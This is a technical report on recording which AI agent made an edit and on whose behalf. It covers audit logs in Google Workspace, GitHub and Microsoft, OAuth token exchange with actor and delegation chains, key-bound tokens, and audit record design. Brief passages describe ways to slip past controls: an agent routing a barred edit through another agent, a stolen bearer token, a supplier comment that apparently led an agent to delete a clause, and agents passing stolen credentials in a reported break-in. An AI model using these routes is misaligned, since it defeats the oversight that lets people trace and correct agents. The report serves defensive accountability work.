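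For Studio flows, colleagues and administrators may see different names. Google's *Manage flow attribution visibility (beta)* describes a setting, on by default, that shows colleagues both the flow's name and its owner's. Some Workspace apps don't support this and always show the owner. The page doesn't list those apps, so it's unclear what a document's version history would show. A change that the flow wrote and the owner only approved may also appear under the owner's name.

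In the audit log, the owner remains the actor, and Google adds details of the flow. Quinney writes that the log records both the flow and the user whose authority it used, whichever name colleagues see. Studio's own log also has an identifier for each run. For edits in Drive, Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) lists the flow's identifier and information about the owner but doesn't mention the run, so an administrator may have to match the two logs by time to identify the run. When Google announced these additions in August 2026, they applied only to newly created flows.

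Microsoft's sign-in logs can separate agents from people, but the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the API through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data, are less helpful. These logs list agent identities as applications and agents that have user accounts as users, so Microsoft tells administrators to combine them with the sign-in logs. According to Microsoft, the audit log also records the creation of an agent's user account as "Create user", so someone who read only that entry could mistake the agent for a new employee.

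| Product and date of documentation | Name in version history | Name in audit log | Keeps the requester? | Separates runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot (March to August 2026) | Copilot, with the requester as co-author | Copilot, marked as an agent | Yes | Yes, by session |
| Google Studio flows (August 2026) | Flow and owner in apps that support it; not stated for Docs | Owner, with the flow's identifier | Only if the owner is the requester | Yes in Studio's log; not stated for Drive's |
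| Other apps that edit files in Google Drive (March 2026) | Last signed-in user | User, with the app's identifier | Only if the app uses the requester's account | No field listed |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID (undated) | None, as Entra doesn't store documents | Agent, as an application or a user | Not through the agent's identifier alone | Not through the agent's identifier alone |

### Reading Google's app and impersonation fields

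Most agents that edit Google files aren't Studio flows, so an administrator has to rely on the general fields for apps. Google's *Admin SDK API*, which documents the interface for downloading these logs, lists the same app and impersonation fields as the Drive log. Google (2026) extended the application details to more of its logs in April 2026.

The impersonation field is easy to misread because it covers only domain-wide delegation. If Ana had approved the drafting agent through OAuth, the agent would act in her name, but by Google's definition the field wouldn't be set to true. An administrator could then wrongly conclude that Ana had made the edit herself.

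The client ID is the better clue. Afi, which backs up Workspace data, impersonates users much as Glean does, and tells customers to recognise its downloads by its client ID. This works because the ID belongs to one product with a known purpose. Six agents inside one app would need separate client IDs to be told apart, like those for Studio flows.

### The agent's name without the requester's

Giving an agent its own account can also remove the requester's name from the log. Suppose Ben connected the drafting agent with his own token. The log listed its edits under his name, which hid the agent but correctly identified who had requested them. The team then gives the agent its own account and adds it to a chat channel where anyone can ask it for work. When Ben asks it there to shorten the supplier contract, the log correctly lists drafting-agent as the editor but no longer shows that Ben requested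 the edit.

Uncertainty about who made a request grows with the number of people in the channel. If 40 members are equally likely to have asked, the entry lacks log₂(40), or 5.32, bits of the information needed to identify the requester, compared with 4.58 bits for the docs-bot entry. The agent's own account shows which agent acted, but the team made the requester much harder to identify when it opened the agent to more people.

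The owner's name doesn't show who prompted the agent to act. If Ana had built the drafting agent as a Studio flow that starts when a message arrives, the log would list her as the actor, along with the flow and the run. Google's list of fields distinguishes a user's test run from an automatic run, but it has no field for the person whose message started the run. A colleague who saw Ana's name beside the flow's might reasonably think she had asked for the change.

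The team can often find the request in the channel by comparing times. This is harder if Ben and a colleague both asked for changes to the contract around 14:05. A colleague might also have replied to Ben's message with "and drop anything that's already on the supplier's website", in which case the deletion followed from two people's instructions. If the run starts automatically every Monday at nine, nobody made a request that day, so the team needs to know who set up the schedule.

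GitHub made a small version of this mistake when its generated release notes, the lists of changes that accompany a new version of a program, credited Copilot's pull requests to Copilot alone. Since June 2026 the notes have credited the person who asked, "with @copilot", according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). GitHub could do this because it had kept the requester's name with each pull request. The team's agent could also keep a record of who asked by saving the chat message's sender and identifier at the start of each run. To get Ben's name into the workspace's own log, the agent would need a credential that names both him and the agent.

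### Hundreds of copies under one name

The team also can't tell from an account which copy of an agent acted. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (the model together with its instructions, tools and credentials) and the running process. They note that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. An account like drafting-agent usually stands for the configured agent.

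Suppose the team starts 300 copies of the price agent to update 300 price lists at once. One copy misreads a currency and enters the wrong prices in several lists. All the edits appear under price-agent within the same few minutes, so neither the name nor the time identifies the faulty copy. Without other evidence, all 300 copies are equally likely to be at fault, which leaves 8.23 bits of uncertainty. Suspending the account stops all 300 copies, just as cancelling docs-bot's key stopped all six agents.

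SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, can give every process its own identity, and Otsuka and colleagues consider it the most mature option for authentication. But if all 300 processes use one workspace account, the workspace's log will still attribute every action to that account. The log must also include an identifier for each run, as GitHub's does for Copilot sessions.

The software behind an account can change too. Ana might give the drafting agent new instructions in March and a different model in May, but all its edits would carry the same name. Even without such changes, a model can respond differently to the same input. If the team gave the agent the old contract again and it left the clause alone, that wouldn't prove it had left the clause alone on Tuesday.

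### What an account name proves

How much an account's name proves depends on who could have created the account. In the team's workspace, only an administrator can add drafting-agent, so its name is good evidence of where an edit came from, as long as nobody else has its key. On a public service, anyone could register an account called "acme-drafting-agent". The name would then show that several edits came from the same account, but not that Acme's agent made them.

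Impersonating Copilot in a commit doesn't require an account, because Git lets anyone name Copilot as the author. Since April 2026, Copilot has signed all its commits, and GitHub marks them as verified (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). A newer commit in Copilot's name without this mark is therefore suspicious.

A signature is still only evidence of where a commit came from. A genuine commit from Copilot may contain a mistake or follow an instruction that someone hid in a document. Otsuka and colleagues likewise point out that credentials in general don't guarantee how a verified agent will behave.

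### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia has had automated editors since the early 2000s, and its English-language edition has rules similar to the remedy described here. A bot needs an account separate from its operator's, normally with a name that identifies it as a bot. Its user page must identify the operator, who is responsible for its edits. Before the bot starts work, the operator describes the task to a group of experienced volunteers, who usually ask for a trial before approving it. Readers of the list of recent changes can hide edits by approved bots. An administrator can block a malfunctioning bot without blocking the operator's own account.

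The rules forbid most shared accounts. An ordinary account should represent one person, and people may not share its password. Several people may maintain one bot account if they disclose this, which is sensible because readers can already see from the account's name that software made the edits. Some bots also name the requester. For example, Citation bot, which tidies references on request, records in its edit summary who suggested the edit.

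Wikipedia's bot policy applies to software that edits without a person deciding on each change, so an AI agent that works this way needs approval like any other bot. But approval covers a described task, such as repairing dead links, and volunteers can judge from a trial whether the bot does it properly. That is harder with an agent whose model chooses what to do, because 50 good edits in a trial are weaker evidence of what it will do with the next article. Wikipedia also has many volunteers who watch for bad edits in public, whereas Ana's team has four people and missed a deleted clause for three days.

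### Is an agent only a tool?

One could object that an agent is only a tool, so the history should name the person responsible for an edit and leave the agent out. GitHub's author search is close to this approach. Since June 2026, a search for a person's pull requests has also returned those that Copilot opened for them. GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026) describes both kinds as pull requests "you authored".

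There is a good case for naming the person in the version history instead of the agent. An agent can't pay for a cancelled order, explain itself to the supplier or lose its job. Otsuka and colleagues, who want agents to have identities, also point out that agents have no legal personhood and derive their authority from a person or an organisation. If the history names the drafting agent, Ben can say that the agent deleted the clause, although he asked for the change and could have read the result. Nobody expects the history to name the spelling checker or the find-and-replace command, which also alter people's text, and it's hard to say how independent a program must be to deserve a mention. Wikipedia's bot policy treats people who make disruptive edits on a large scale the same way whether they used a bot, a script or their own hands.

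Yet Wikipedia requires separate accounts for bots, because who is responsible and what made the edit are two different facts. An accident report identifies the car as well as the driver, since faulty brakes could affect other people who drive the same model. If only Ben's name appeared on the deletion, the team would know whom to ask about the contract, but not that it should check the agent's other four edits from that run, correct the agent's instructions or suspend it before someone else uses it. Find-and-replace doesn't need these checks because it does what the person typed, whereas the drafting agent decided for itself that the clause could be deleted.

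The objection also holds only if the history shows the right person's name. With Ana's token in the drafting agent's settings, the history would show Ana's name, though she neither asked for the change nor saw it. Showing the agent's name instead at least prevents colleagues from blaming her for typing it.

The objection is stronger when a person reviews each change before it takes effect. When Ana reads an agent's suggestion for one sentence and inserts it herself, little is lost if the history names only her. This depends on her reading it. If she approves 80 suggestions in a minute, the history shows who accepted the changes but very little about how they came about. The objection also holds in disputes over who has to pay for a mistake, because an agent's name alone doesn't settle them.

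Some version histories can record only one name for each change. For an agent that works unattended, its own name is usually the better choice, provided that colleagues can look up its owner. If the change is recorded under drafting-agent, they can find Ana in the register of accounts, but if it is recorded under Ana's name, they can't tell that an agent made it. They can't identify Ben, who wrote the request in the channel, from either name.

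## How can one credential name both the person and the agent?

An audit log can record both Ben and the drafting agent for the same edit only if the workspace receives both names. An ordinary token identifies one account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), which engineers usually cite as RFC 8693, provides a standard way to add a second name. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, approved it for software in general, including agents.

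### Impersonation and delegation

The standard describes two ways for a program to act for Ana. With impersonation, the program receives a token that identifies only Ana, so the workspace can't distinguish the program from her. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the token identifies both of them. The program may have the same permissions either way.

Impersonation under this standard is safer than pasting Ana's token into an agent's settings, because the agent receives a separate token that can expire within minutes and cover only one kind of operation. But a colleague who reads the version history still sees only Ana's name on the edit.

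### From two tokens to one

Suppose that the team's workspace supports token exchange. On the Monday after the team discovers the missing clause, Ana asks the drafting agent to put it back:

1. Ana signs in to the agent's application, which receives a token that represents her. This is the subject token.
2. The application also has a token that represents the agent. This is the actor token.
3. The application sends both to the authorization server, which issues tokens for the workspace, and asks for a new token that covers only editing documents there.
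4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that its rules let the drafting agent act for Ana.
5. The server returns a new token, and the application sends it to the workspace with the edit.

The new token can be a JSON Web Token (JWT), which consists of labelled fields, or "claims", and usually the server's signature. Without the signature and the expiry time, it might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "login-server",
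  "aud": "workspace",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "documents:edit",
  "act": { "sub": "drafting-agent" }
}
```

The token's `sub` (subject) field names the person whose authority the agent is using, and its `act` (actor) field names the agent. The `iss` field names the server that issued the token, and `aud` names the service that should accept it. Because the server signed the token, the agent can't replace Ana's name with Ben's without invalidating the signature.

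Some published examples reverse the two fields, putting the agent in `sub` and the person in `act`. Under the standard, such a token would mean that Ana is acting for the drafting agent, so a compliant workspace would check the agent's permissions instead of hers.

A connector can use the same procedure. MCP forbids the connector from forwarding Ben's token to the workspace, but the connector can exchange that token for one the workspace accepts. The log can then show Ben's name, and the connector doesn't have to store a workspace token for each person.

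### When the new token leaves out the agent

The actor token is optional. In the standard's first worked example, a server exchanges a user's token for one it can use to call a second server. The server sends no actor token, and the token it receives names only the user. If a developer copied this example for the team's connector, the log would show Ben's name but not the agent's or the connector's.

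Even if the application sends both tokens, the authorization server determines whether the new token names both the person and the agent. An application that requests delegation could therefore receive an impersonation token.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes stricter rules. If an application requests a delegated token and the server can't confirm the agent's identity or its right to act for Ana, the server must refuse the request and may not issue an ordinary token instead. The draft also requires the actor claim to identify the organisation or system that assigned the agent's identifier, since two companies could each have a "drafting-agent".

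### Permission to act

The authorization server needs some basis for deciding that the drafting agent may act for Ana. One option is the `may_act` claim, which the server that issues Ana's subject token can include in it:

```
"may_act": { "sub": "drafting-agent" }
```

When the application asks for the exchange, the server compares this name with the one in the actor token. If the formatting agent obtained Ana's subject token and presented it with its own actor token, the names wouldn't match. The server could refuse the exchange, unless another rule allowed the formatting agent to act for her.

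Investigators can easily confuse the two claims. `may_act` shows that the drafting agent had permission to act for Ana, while `act` shows that it obtained a token to do so. McGuinness would forbid servers from copying `may_act` into the new token, which would keep the permission out of the workspace's records. The rule would also prevent the permission from extending to a second agent that the drafting agent calls, so the server would need a separate approval or policy for that agent.

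### When one agent calls another

Suppose the drafting agent restores the clause and then asks the formatting agent to renumber the contract. It sends the formatting agent a delegated token, and the formatting agent exchanges this for a token to use in the workspace. The new token keeps Ana as the subject and nests one actor claim inside another:

```
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "aud": "workspace",
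  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "documents:edit",
  "act": {
    "sub": "formatting-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "drafting-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is making the request, and the innermost actor was the first to act. Here, the formatting agent is editing the contract because the drafting agent called it on Ana's behalf.

The chain can have more entries than there are agents, because some servers add an agent's name each time it exchanges its own token, for example to reduce its permissions before a sensitive step. McGuinness's draft lets the server leave the chain unchanged for these exchanges.

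Jones and colleagues require the receiving application to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors only for information. Suppose the workspace bars the drafting agent from the price lists but lets Ana and the formatting agent edit them. The drafting agent could get a price changed by asking the formatting agent to do it, because the workspace would have to ignore the drafting agent's name when deciding whether to allow the edit. The authorization server could prevent this by refusing the second exchange, but the team would have to write that rule.

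### What the workspace has to do with the token

When the workspace receives Ana's delegated token, it has to do more than look up an account:

1. It checks the signature, the issuer and the expiry time, and that the token is meant for this workspace.
2. It reads the subject and the current actor.
3. It checks that Ana may edit the contract, that the token covers editing and that the drafting agent may do this for her.
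4. It saves both names with the revision and in the audit log.

If the workspace skipped the agent's part of the third step, the drafting agent could edit every price list that Ana can. Under McGuinness's draft, an application that accepts a token as proof of delegated access must not ignore the actor claim and should consider both parties. However, the draft lets each organisation decide which agents may act for whom.

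The standard doesn't tell the workspace what to store. If the workspace carries out the fourth step, its audit log might contain this line:

```
Mon 10:32  user=ana  actor=drafting-agent  action=edit  file=supplier-contract
```

Unlike the docs-bot entry, this line identifies both the agent and the requester, provided that Ana really made the request. If the workspace stores only the subject, the line will be the same as for an edit Ana typed herself. The authorization server correctly issued a delegated token, but the edit looks like impersonation to anyone reading the history. The token may have expired within minutes, and probably nobody kept a copy.

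An intermediate system can lose the agent's name too. South suggests that a company with older software could put a gateway in front of it to read the detailed token and exchange it for a simple API key that the software accepts. The company could keep using the software, but the software's own log would show only the key's account. The gateway would have to record both the person's name and the agent's, and an investigator would have to know that the gateway exists.

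### The subject isn't always the requester

The exchange proves whose authority the agent used, but that person may not be the one who made the request. On Tuesday, Ben asked for a shorter contract while the drafting agent was using Ana's token. If the agent had exchanged that token for a delegated one, the new token would have listed Ana as the subject and the agent as the actor. The team would have known at once which agent deleted the clause, but would still have questioned Ana about Ben's request.

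To name the right person, the agent's application must present Ben's token when Ben makes a request. A message in a chat channel doesn't contain a token, so each person would have to approve the agent beforehand. The application could then store each person's token and present the sender's. If a bug made it present the wrong one, the authorization server would issue a valid, signed token naming the wrong person.

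Long tasks raise a similar problem, because Ana's token may expire before the agent finishes. An application can use a refresh token to get new tokens when the person isn't present. The standard allows the server to issue one in an exchange, but says that servers typically won't. An agent that works overnight may therefore need another arrangement, such as acting under its own name.

### Where vendors put the agent's name

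Many services identify an agent only by its OAuth client ID, according to McGuinness. Because several agents can share one ID, McGuinness's draft treats the client and the actor as separate facts. South instead allows the agent's name in either `act` or `azp`, a field that identifies the client. An administrator who searched only for actor claims would miss agents that a vendor recorded in `azp`.

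Auth0, a company that provides login systems for other companies' software, puts the agent's identity in different places depending on how the agent gets its token:

| How the agent gets its token | Subject | Actor claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent logs in as itself | Agent | None |
| A person logs in through the agent's application | Person | Agent |
| The agent exchanges a person's token | Person | Agent, with the application where the person logged in nested inside |

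The first arrangement suits a scheduled price update that nobody requested. If the workspace saved only the subject, its log would name the agent for the scheduled update and Ana for an edit she requested, even if the same agent made both changes.

Auth0 can add a label, `sub_profile`, that identifies a subject or an actor as a user or an AI agent. Developers have to turn the label on for each service that receives tokens, and Auth0 warns them to check first that their software can handle a subject that isn't a person. The label comes from another draft, *OAuth Entity Profiles* (2026), which defines a common vocabulary for the parties in a token. Without the label, someone reading a log has to guess from an identifier like "agt_1a2b3c" whether it belongs to an agent.

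The nested entry in the third case could also mislead investigators who assume that every entry in the chain names an agent. This entry names the application where the person logged in, such as a web page, so they would look for an agent that doesn't exist. Auth0 says it has adopted McGuinness's draft, but the extra entry seems to depart from that draft, under which the server starts a new chain if the incoming token has no actor claim.

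### Which process holds the token?

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Suppose the formatting agent runs on the same server as the drafting agent and finds the drafting agent's delegated token in a shared file. If it uses that token, the workspace will record the drafting agent as the actor. The recorded name shows which agent the authorization server issued the token for, but not which program sent the request.

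One remedy is to tie the token to a cryptographic key. With DPoP, an OAuth extension for this purpose, the agent's software holds a private key, and the token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. The software signs a short proof for each request, and the workspace checks that the proof was signed with the private key that corresponds to the fingerprint. The formatting agent could still copy the token but couldn't use it without the private key.

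If 300 copies of the price agent share one private key, the proof doesn't identify the copy that made a mistake. Each copy needs its own key and name. SPIFFE can provide both automatically by giving each program a short-lived credential after checking where and how the program is running. McGuinness recommends using this kind of credential as an agent's actor token. The actor claim could then contain "price-agent/copy-217" instead of "price-agent".

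South points out that SPIFFE depends on control of the computers involved. Ana's company can check what runs on its own servers, but an outside service can't and has to trust the company's word. South also wants agents' identities to include the model and its version. Even a separate name for each copy of an agent may not show which run made an edit, because one process can carry out several runs in turn.

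Withdrawing permission doesn't necessarily stop an agent that already has a token. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, and Jones and colleagues leave each system to pass on a cancellation. In their examples, the new tokens last between a minute and an hour. If Ana cancelled her subject token at 10:35, an agent with a one-hour token issued at 10:30 might be able to keep editing in her name until 11:30.

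### Can the team trust the earlier names in a chain?

The workspace's only evidence that the drafting agent called the formatting agent is the authorization server's signature on the nested token. If an attacker controlled the server, or its software had a fault, the chain could include an agent that took no part. Two drafts from 2026 would add evidence for each handover.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of signed records alongside the actor claim. Each record shows which agent handed over the work, which agent received it and when. It can also include the receiving agent's permissions and a summary of the task, such as "renumber the clauses of the supplier contract". The server must sign every record, and the draft recommends that the agent handing over the work sign it too, so that neither could invent or deny a handover alone.

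In *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026), the agent that receives the work provides the signature. The formatting agent would sign a statement that it was acting for Ana and that the new token was for the workspace. The statement covers which service the agent may contact but not what it does there, so it wouldn't show that the formatting agent had agreed to renumber anything.

McGuinness acknowledges that this protects only services that require such proofs. A dishonest server could leave them out, and a service that accepts tokens without them would not detect the omission. The proofs also make tokens longer with every handover. McGuinness describes a competing draft that avoids this growth by keeping the agents' signatures at the authorization server, but an investigator would then depend on that server having saved them.

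Both proposals concern who handed work to whom. In the break-in at Hugging Face, agents passed requests and stolen credentials to one another on a message board without contacting any authorization server, so no chain of tokens would have recorded those requests.

### How far along the proposals are

Token exchange is an approved IETF standard, but the proposals that would adapt it to agents are much less settled:

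| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenID Foundation white paper (South) | Advice to use delegation instead of impersonation | Published October 2025; not a standard |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Common rules for actor claims | Draft of April 2026; expires 1 November 2026 |
| *OAuth Entity Profiles* | Labels for people, agents and other software | Draft of April 2026 |
| Delegation chain (Liu and colleagues) | A signed record of each handover | Draft of June 2026; expires 8 December 2026 |
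| Hop proofs (McGuinness) | A signature by each agent that receives work | Draft of July 2026; expires 5 January 2027 |

An IETF draft expires after six months unless someone updates it, and its publication doesn't mean the IETF endorses it. Auth0's support shows that at least one vendor finds the actor profile useful. But if the draft changes before approval, a company that logged the original fields might have to interpret old and new entries differently.

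### Logs in different organisations

Suppose the drafting agent sends the restored clause to another company's translation agent, and that agent saves the translation in its own company's system. Ana's company has a record of the request, and the other company has a record of the edit. The token can carry Ana's name to the other company, but it doesn't combine the two logs.

McGuinness's draft lets a server in another organisation use a different identifier for the same person, so Ana could become "user-8842" in the translator's records. Jones and colleagues advise putting as little personal information in tokens as possible, which may mean using a pseudonym. This protects Ana's privacy, since the translator probably doesn't need to know who she is. But to trace an action to Ana, an investigator would need the table that links the two identifiers, and the company that holds it might not want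 to share it.

South gives the example of an agent that collects a customer's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. South describes an IETF draft under which the agent exchanges a token from one organisation for a token from the next, and claims that this ensures "a complete audit trail". This is too optimistic, because each organisation would also have to save the names it received, keep the records for long enough and give investigators access to them. The organisations would also need a shared request number, because the customer may have started several similar requests on the same day.

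### Agents in a browser

Token exchange doesn't help when an agent works in a browser where Ana has already signed in, because the browser sends her session token and nothing requests a delegated token from the authorization server.

South describes a different remedy called Web Bot Auth, which was still a proposal in 2025. An agent's software adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so a website can recognise which agent platform sent them. If the workspace checked this signature as well as Ana's session, it could log both her name and the platform's. But the signature identifies the platform, not the particular agent, and it works only if the platform chooses to sign.

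### One subject, several people

A delegated token can identify a chain of agents but only one subject, so it works well for an agent that acts for one person at a time and poorly for one that answers a whole team in a chat channel.

The choice of subject also affects what the agent may read and reveal, as in the earlier salary file example. South notes that there is no standard way to limit an agent to the permissions that everyone in the channel has in common. A company could write its own rules for this, but the token would still need a subject, and naming everyone in the channel wouldn't identify a person who can explain an edit.

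The same problem arises when a colleague adds an instruction to Ben's request. The agent's application could make two edits with two tokens, one for each person. But if the agent deletes the cancellation clause because of both messages, neither token would name everyone who asked for the deletion.

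## What should an audit record of an agent's action contain?

A token can name only one subject, but an audit record can list everyone whose message led to an edit. It can also hold facts that don't belong in a token, such as which version of the contract the agent changed and who approved the result. Suppose that the team had set up delegated tokens before the faulty run, so that the workspace received both Ben's name and the drafting agent's. It could then have kept a record with these fields for every edit:

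| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Requester | Who asked for the work? |
| Agent, copy and version | Which agent acted, in which running copy, with which instructions and model? |
| Run | Which other edits belong to the same piece of work? |
| Permission grant and its limits | Who allowed the agent to do this, and what did the permission cover? |
| Credential identifier | Which token or key did the agent use? |
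| Operation | What did the agent do? |
| Object, with revisions before and after | What changed, and which two texts should a reader compare? |
| Time | When did it happen? |
| Source of the instruction | What was the agent told, and what had it read? |
| Approver | Who checked the change? |
| Outcome | Did the workspace save the change or refuse it? |

The requester field has to be a list, because one person may add to another's request. If a run starts on a schedule, the field should name whoever set up the schedule.

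For the agent's version, Otsuka and colleagues list an artefact for each level of identity, including hashes of the model's weights and of the configured agent's instructions. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters a single word. If every record includes the hash of the instructions, the team can tell whether Ana changed them between two edits. The team can't hash the weights of a model that another company runs, so it has to record the version the provider reports.

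The record needs separate fields for the grant and the credential because Ben approves the agent once, but the agent's application may obtain a new token every hour. The record should contain the token's identifier and never the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could use a token stored there.

What an operation's name means can change over time. If "tidy document" covered only formatting in August but also deletions in September, an old record would be ambiguous. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, each record points to the version of the operation's definition that applied when the action was taken.

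### The record of the deleted clause

Suppose also that the contract contained a comment from the supplier asking for the cancellation terms to be removed. The complete record of the deletion might look like this:

```
{
  "requester": ["ben"],
  "agent": {
    "name": "drafting-agent",
    "copy": "copy-3",
    "instructions": "sha256:4be1...",
    "model": "example-model-2026-08"
  },
  "run": "drafting-agent/tue-1405",
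  "grant": {
    "id": "grant-31",
    "given_by": "ben",
    "allows": "edit documents in /suppliers",
    "valid": "2026-09-01 to 2026-11-30"
  },
  "credential": "token-7f3a",
  "operation": "delete_text, definition 4",
  "object": {
    "file": "supplier-contract",
    "part": "clause 9",
    "before": "r17",
    "after": "r18"
  },
  "time": "2026-09-15T14:07:32+02:00",
  "instruction": {
    "request": "chat-message-9921",
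    "read": [
      { "item": "supplier-contract@r17", "origin": "team" },
      { "item": "comment-204", "origin": "supplier" }
    ]
  },
  "approver": [],
  "outcome": "saved"
}
```

The run made five edits, so it leaves five records. The other four have the same requester, agent, run and grant, but each has its own operation, time and revision, up to r22.

### Five queries

**Every edit in this run.** A search for the run's name returns the five records.

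To find everything the agent did for Ana, the team can search for her as the requester. That search returns nothing from Tuesday's run, so she didn't request any of its actions. But "for Ana" could also mean with her permission. If the agent had used Ana's permission to carry out Ben's request, the record would list Ben as the requester and Ana as the person who granted permission. The team may need to search by both requester and grant.

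If Ben's approval turns out to be too broad, the team can search for grant-31 and review everything the agent did under it.

An audit record should list who approved the agent's action. An empty list shows that nobody did. Without this field, the team couldn't tell whether the action had skipped review or the log didn't record reviews.

**What was later built on these edits?** The team searches for edits to the contract that started from r18 or a later revision and weren't part of the run. It finds the new delivery period the price agent entered on Wednesday and the sentence about late fees Ben typed on Thursday. Ben's edit turns up only if the log covers people as well as agents. If another agent had read r22 on Wednesday and summarised the contract in the meeting notes, the team could find that edit only through the list of what each run had read, because the notes are a different file.

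Each query depends on a particular field:

| Query | Field it needs | What happens without the field |
|---|---|---|
| Every edit in the run | Run | A search by agent returns 15 edits, ten of them good |
| Everything done for Ana | Requester | The team can find only what agents did with Ana's permission |
| Everything under the grant | Grant | The team has to collect hundreds of token identifiers |
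| Who approved? | Approver | Reviewed and unreviewed edits look the same |
| What was built on the edits? | Revisions, and the list of what the agent read | The team finds later edits but not which text they used, and misses the meeting notes |

An agent that works eight hours a day with one-hour tokens uses 520 tokens over the 65 working days that Ben's grant covers.

The last query returns only candidates, so somebody still has to read the results. If Ben had also corrected a spelling mistake in clause 2 on Thursday, the search would return that edit, even though it has nothing to do with the cancellation terms.

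The five queries don't use the credential identifier or the agent's version, but both are useful in other investigations. If someone stole token-7f3a, the team would search the records for that identifier to find what the thief did. If the agent began deleting clauses after its instructions changed, the version field would link the deletions to the change.

### NIST's list of required content

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is the catalogue of safeguards from which US government systems draw their requirements. The part on auditing contains 56 controls and enhancements, all of which appear in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a page from the US programme that approves cloud services for government. The control called AU-3 covers the content of records. As Tarleton State University's *AU-3* sets out, a record must establish:

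- what type of event occurred;
- when it occurred;
- where it occurred;
- its source;
- its outcome;
- the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it.

A log entry for docs-bot can meet all six items on the checklist. The control's official discussion, reproduced by STIGViewer, lists "user or process identifiers" as examples of suitable content, and docs-bot is such an identifier. An auditor with only this checklist could therefore pass a log that doesn't show which of six agents acted, or for whom.

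Other controls in the catalogue require more. IA-2 requires organisations to identify their users uniquely and to associate that identity with processes acting for them. AU-10 requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", performed certain actions. But STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* places AU-10 in the "high" baseline, the set of controls for systems where a failure would do the most damage. *AU-10 Non-repudiation* reproduces an enhancement that binds the identity of whoever produced a piece of information to that information, at a strength the organisation chooses.

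The catalogue also has an enhancement on restricting shared and group accounts, but myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* doesn't list it under any baseline, so an organisation that follows only the baselines won't encounter it.

NIST has a separate publication, SP 800-171, for contractors that handle sensitive government information. Its second revision required organisations to be able to trace each user's actions uniquely to that user. CSF Tools' *03.03.02* lists this as the predecessor of a current requirement that repeats the six items above.

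### PROV and the SARC tuple

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for describing where data came from. PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as one revision of the contract, and an activity is something that happens over time, such as the run. An agent is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, so PROV's agents include people and organisations as well as software. In simplified notation, the deletion looks like this:

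```
used(run-1405, contract-r17)
used(run-1405, comment-204)
wasGeneratedBy(contract-r18, run-1405)
wasDerivedFrom(contract-r18, contract-r17)
wasAssociatedWith(run-1405, drafting-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(drafting-agent, ben, run-1405)
```

The last line means that the drafting agent acted for Ben in this run. It resembles the actor claim in a token, but it describes responsibility and doesn't prove permission. PROV suits the fifth query particularly well, because a program can follow `used` and `wasDerivedFrom` from one document to the next. PROV has no built-in field for a permission grant or a refused request, but a team can add its own attributes.

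Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a system that checks rules while agents work. It attaches this tuple, or ordered list, to every entry in its log:

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩

P is the chain of parties, from the person who started the work through each agent that passed it on. The planner is the agent that chose the action, and the executor is the one that sent the request. The tuple also contains the tool, the authority for the action (auth), and the rules the system checked, with their results (C_eval).

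The authority for an action is the set of permissions that every person and agent in the chain has. If Ben may edit contracts and price lists but the drafting agent may edit only the supplier folder, the action is limited to that folder. Adding another agent can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

The separate planner and the list of checked rules would be useful additions to the team's record. The tuple contains neither a time nor a document revision, but the surrounding log entry includes the state before and after the action. Besanson also notes that the basic tuple has only one slot for the originating principal, which is awkward when a purchase involves a requester, a manager and the finance department. The architect must then declare whether all of them have to agree or any one is enough.

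Besanson tested the design in a simulation with 50 runs of 1,000 purchase orders each. A checking program found no action with an empty attribution chain. This shows that the software filled in its own fields under controlled conditions, but a complete chain can still contain the wrong name.

### Tracing code line by line

Programmers often want to know only which lines an agent wrote. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for recording this. Each record lists files, ranges of lines, the type of contributor ("human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown") and, optionally, the model and a link to the conversation that produced the code. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among its supporters.

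The format was at version 0.1.0 in January 2026, and its details still needed work. Its schema accepts only two-part version numbers, such as "1.0", so it would reject the specification's own example. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks placed the format in its "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams (*Agent Trace*, 2026).

Agent Trace has no dedicated field for the requester, the grant or the approver. A company could record them in the general metadata field, but other companies' tools might not interpret them correctly.

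Git AI, an open-source extension that is now part of OpenAI, already records similar information. After each tool call that may have changed a file, a hook (a command that runs automatically) marks the new lines as the agent's. When someone commits the code, the extension attaches a Git note with the line ranges for each session, the agent, the model, a human author and a link to the full session. When a squash merge or another operation creates new commits, the extension copies these notes to them, which avoids the loss that affects trailers.

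Git AI still has gaps, including files moved with `git mv`. According to a 2025 version of the documentation, formatting tools could change an AI attribution to a human one (Git AI was then working on a fix). The extension also relies on supported agents to mark their own lines and doesn't try to detect AI code, so lines from an unsupported agent could probably end up under a person's name. The sample output of Git AI's *AI Blame* attributes some lines to Lois Tam and others to Claude Code or Cursor, but it doesn't show who gave the agents their tasks.

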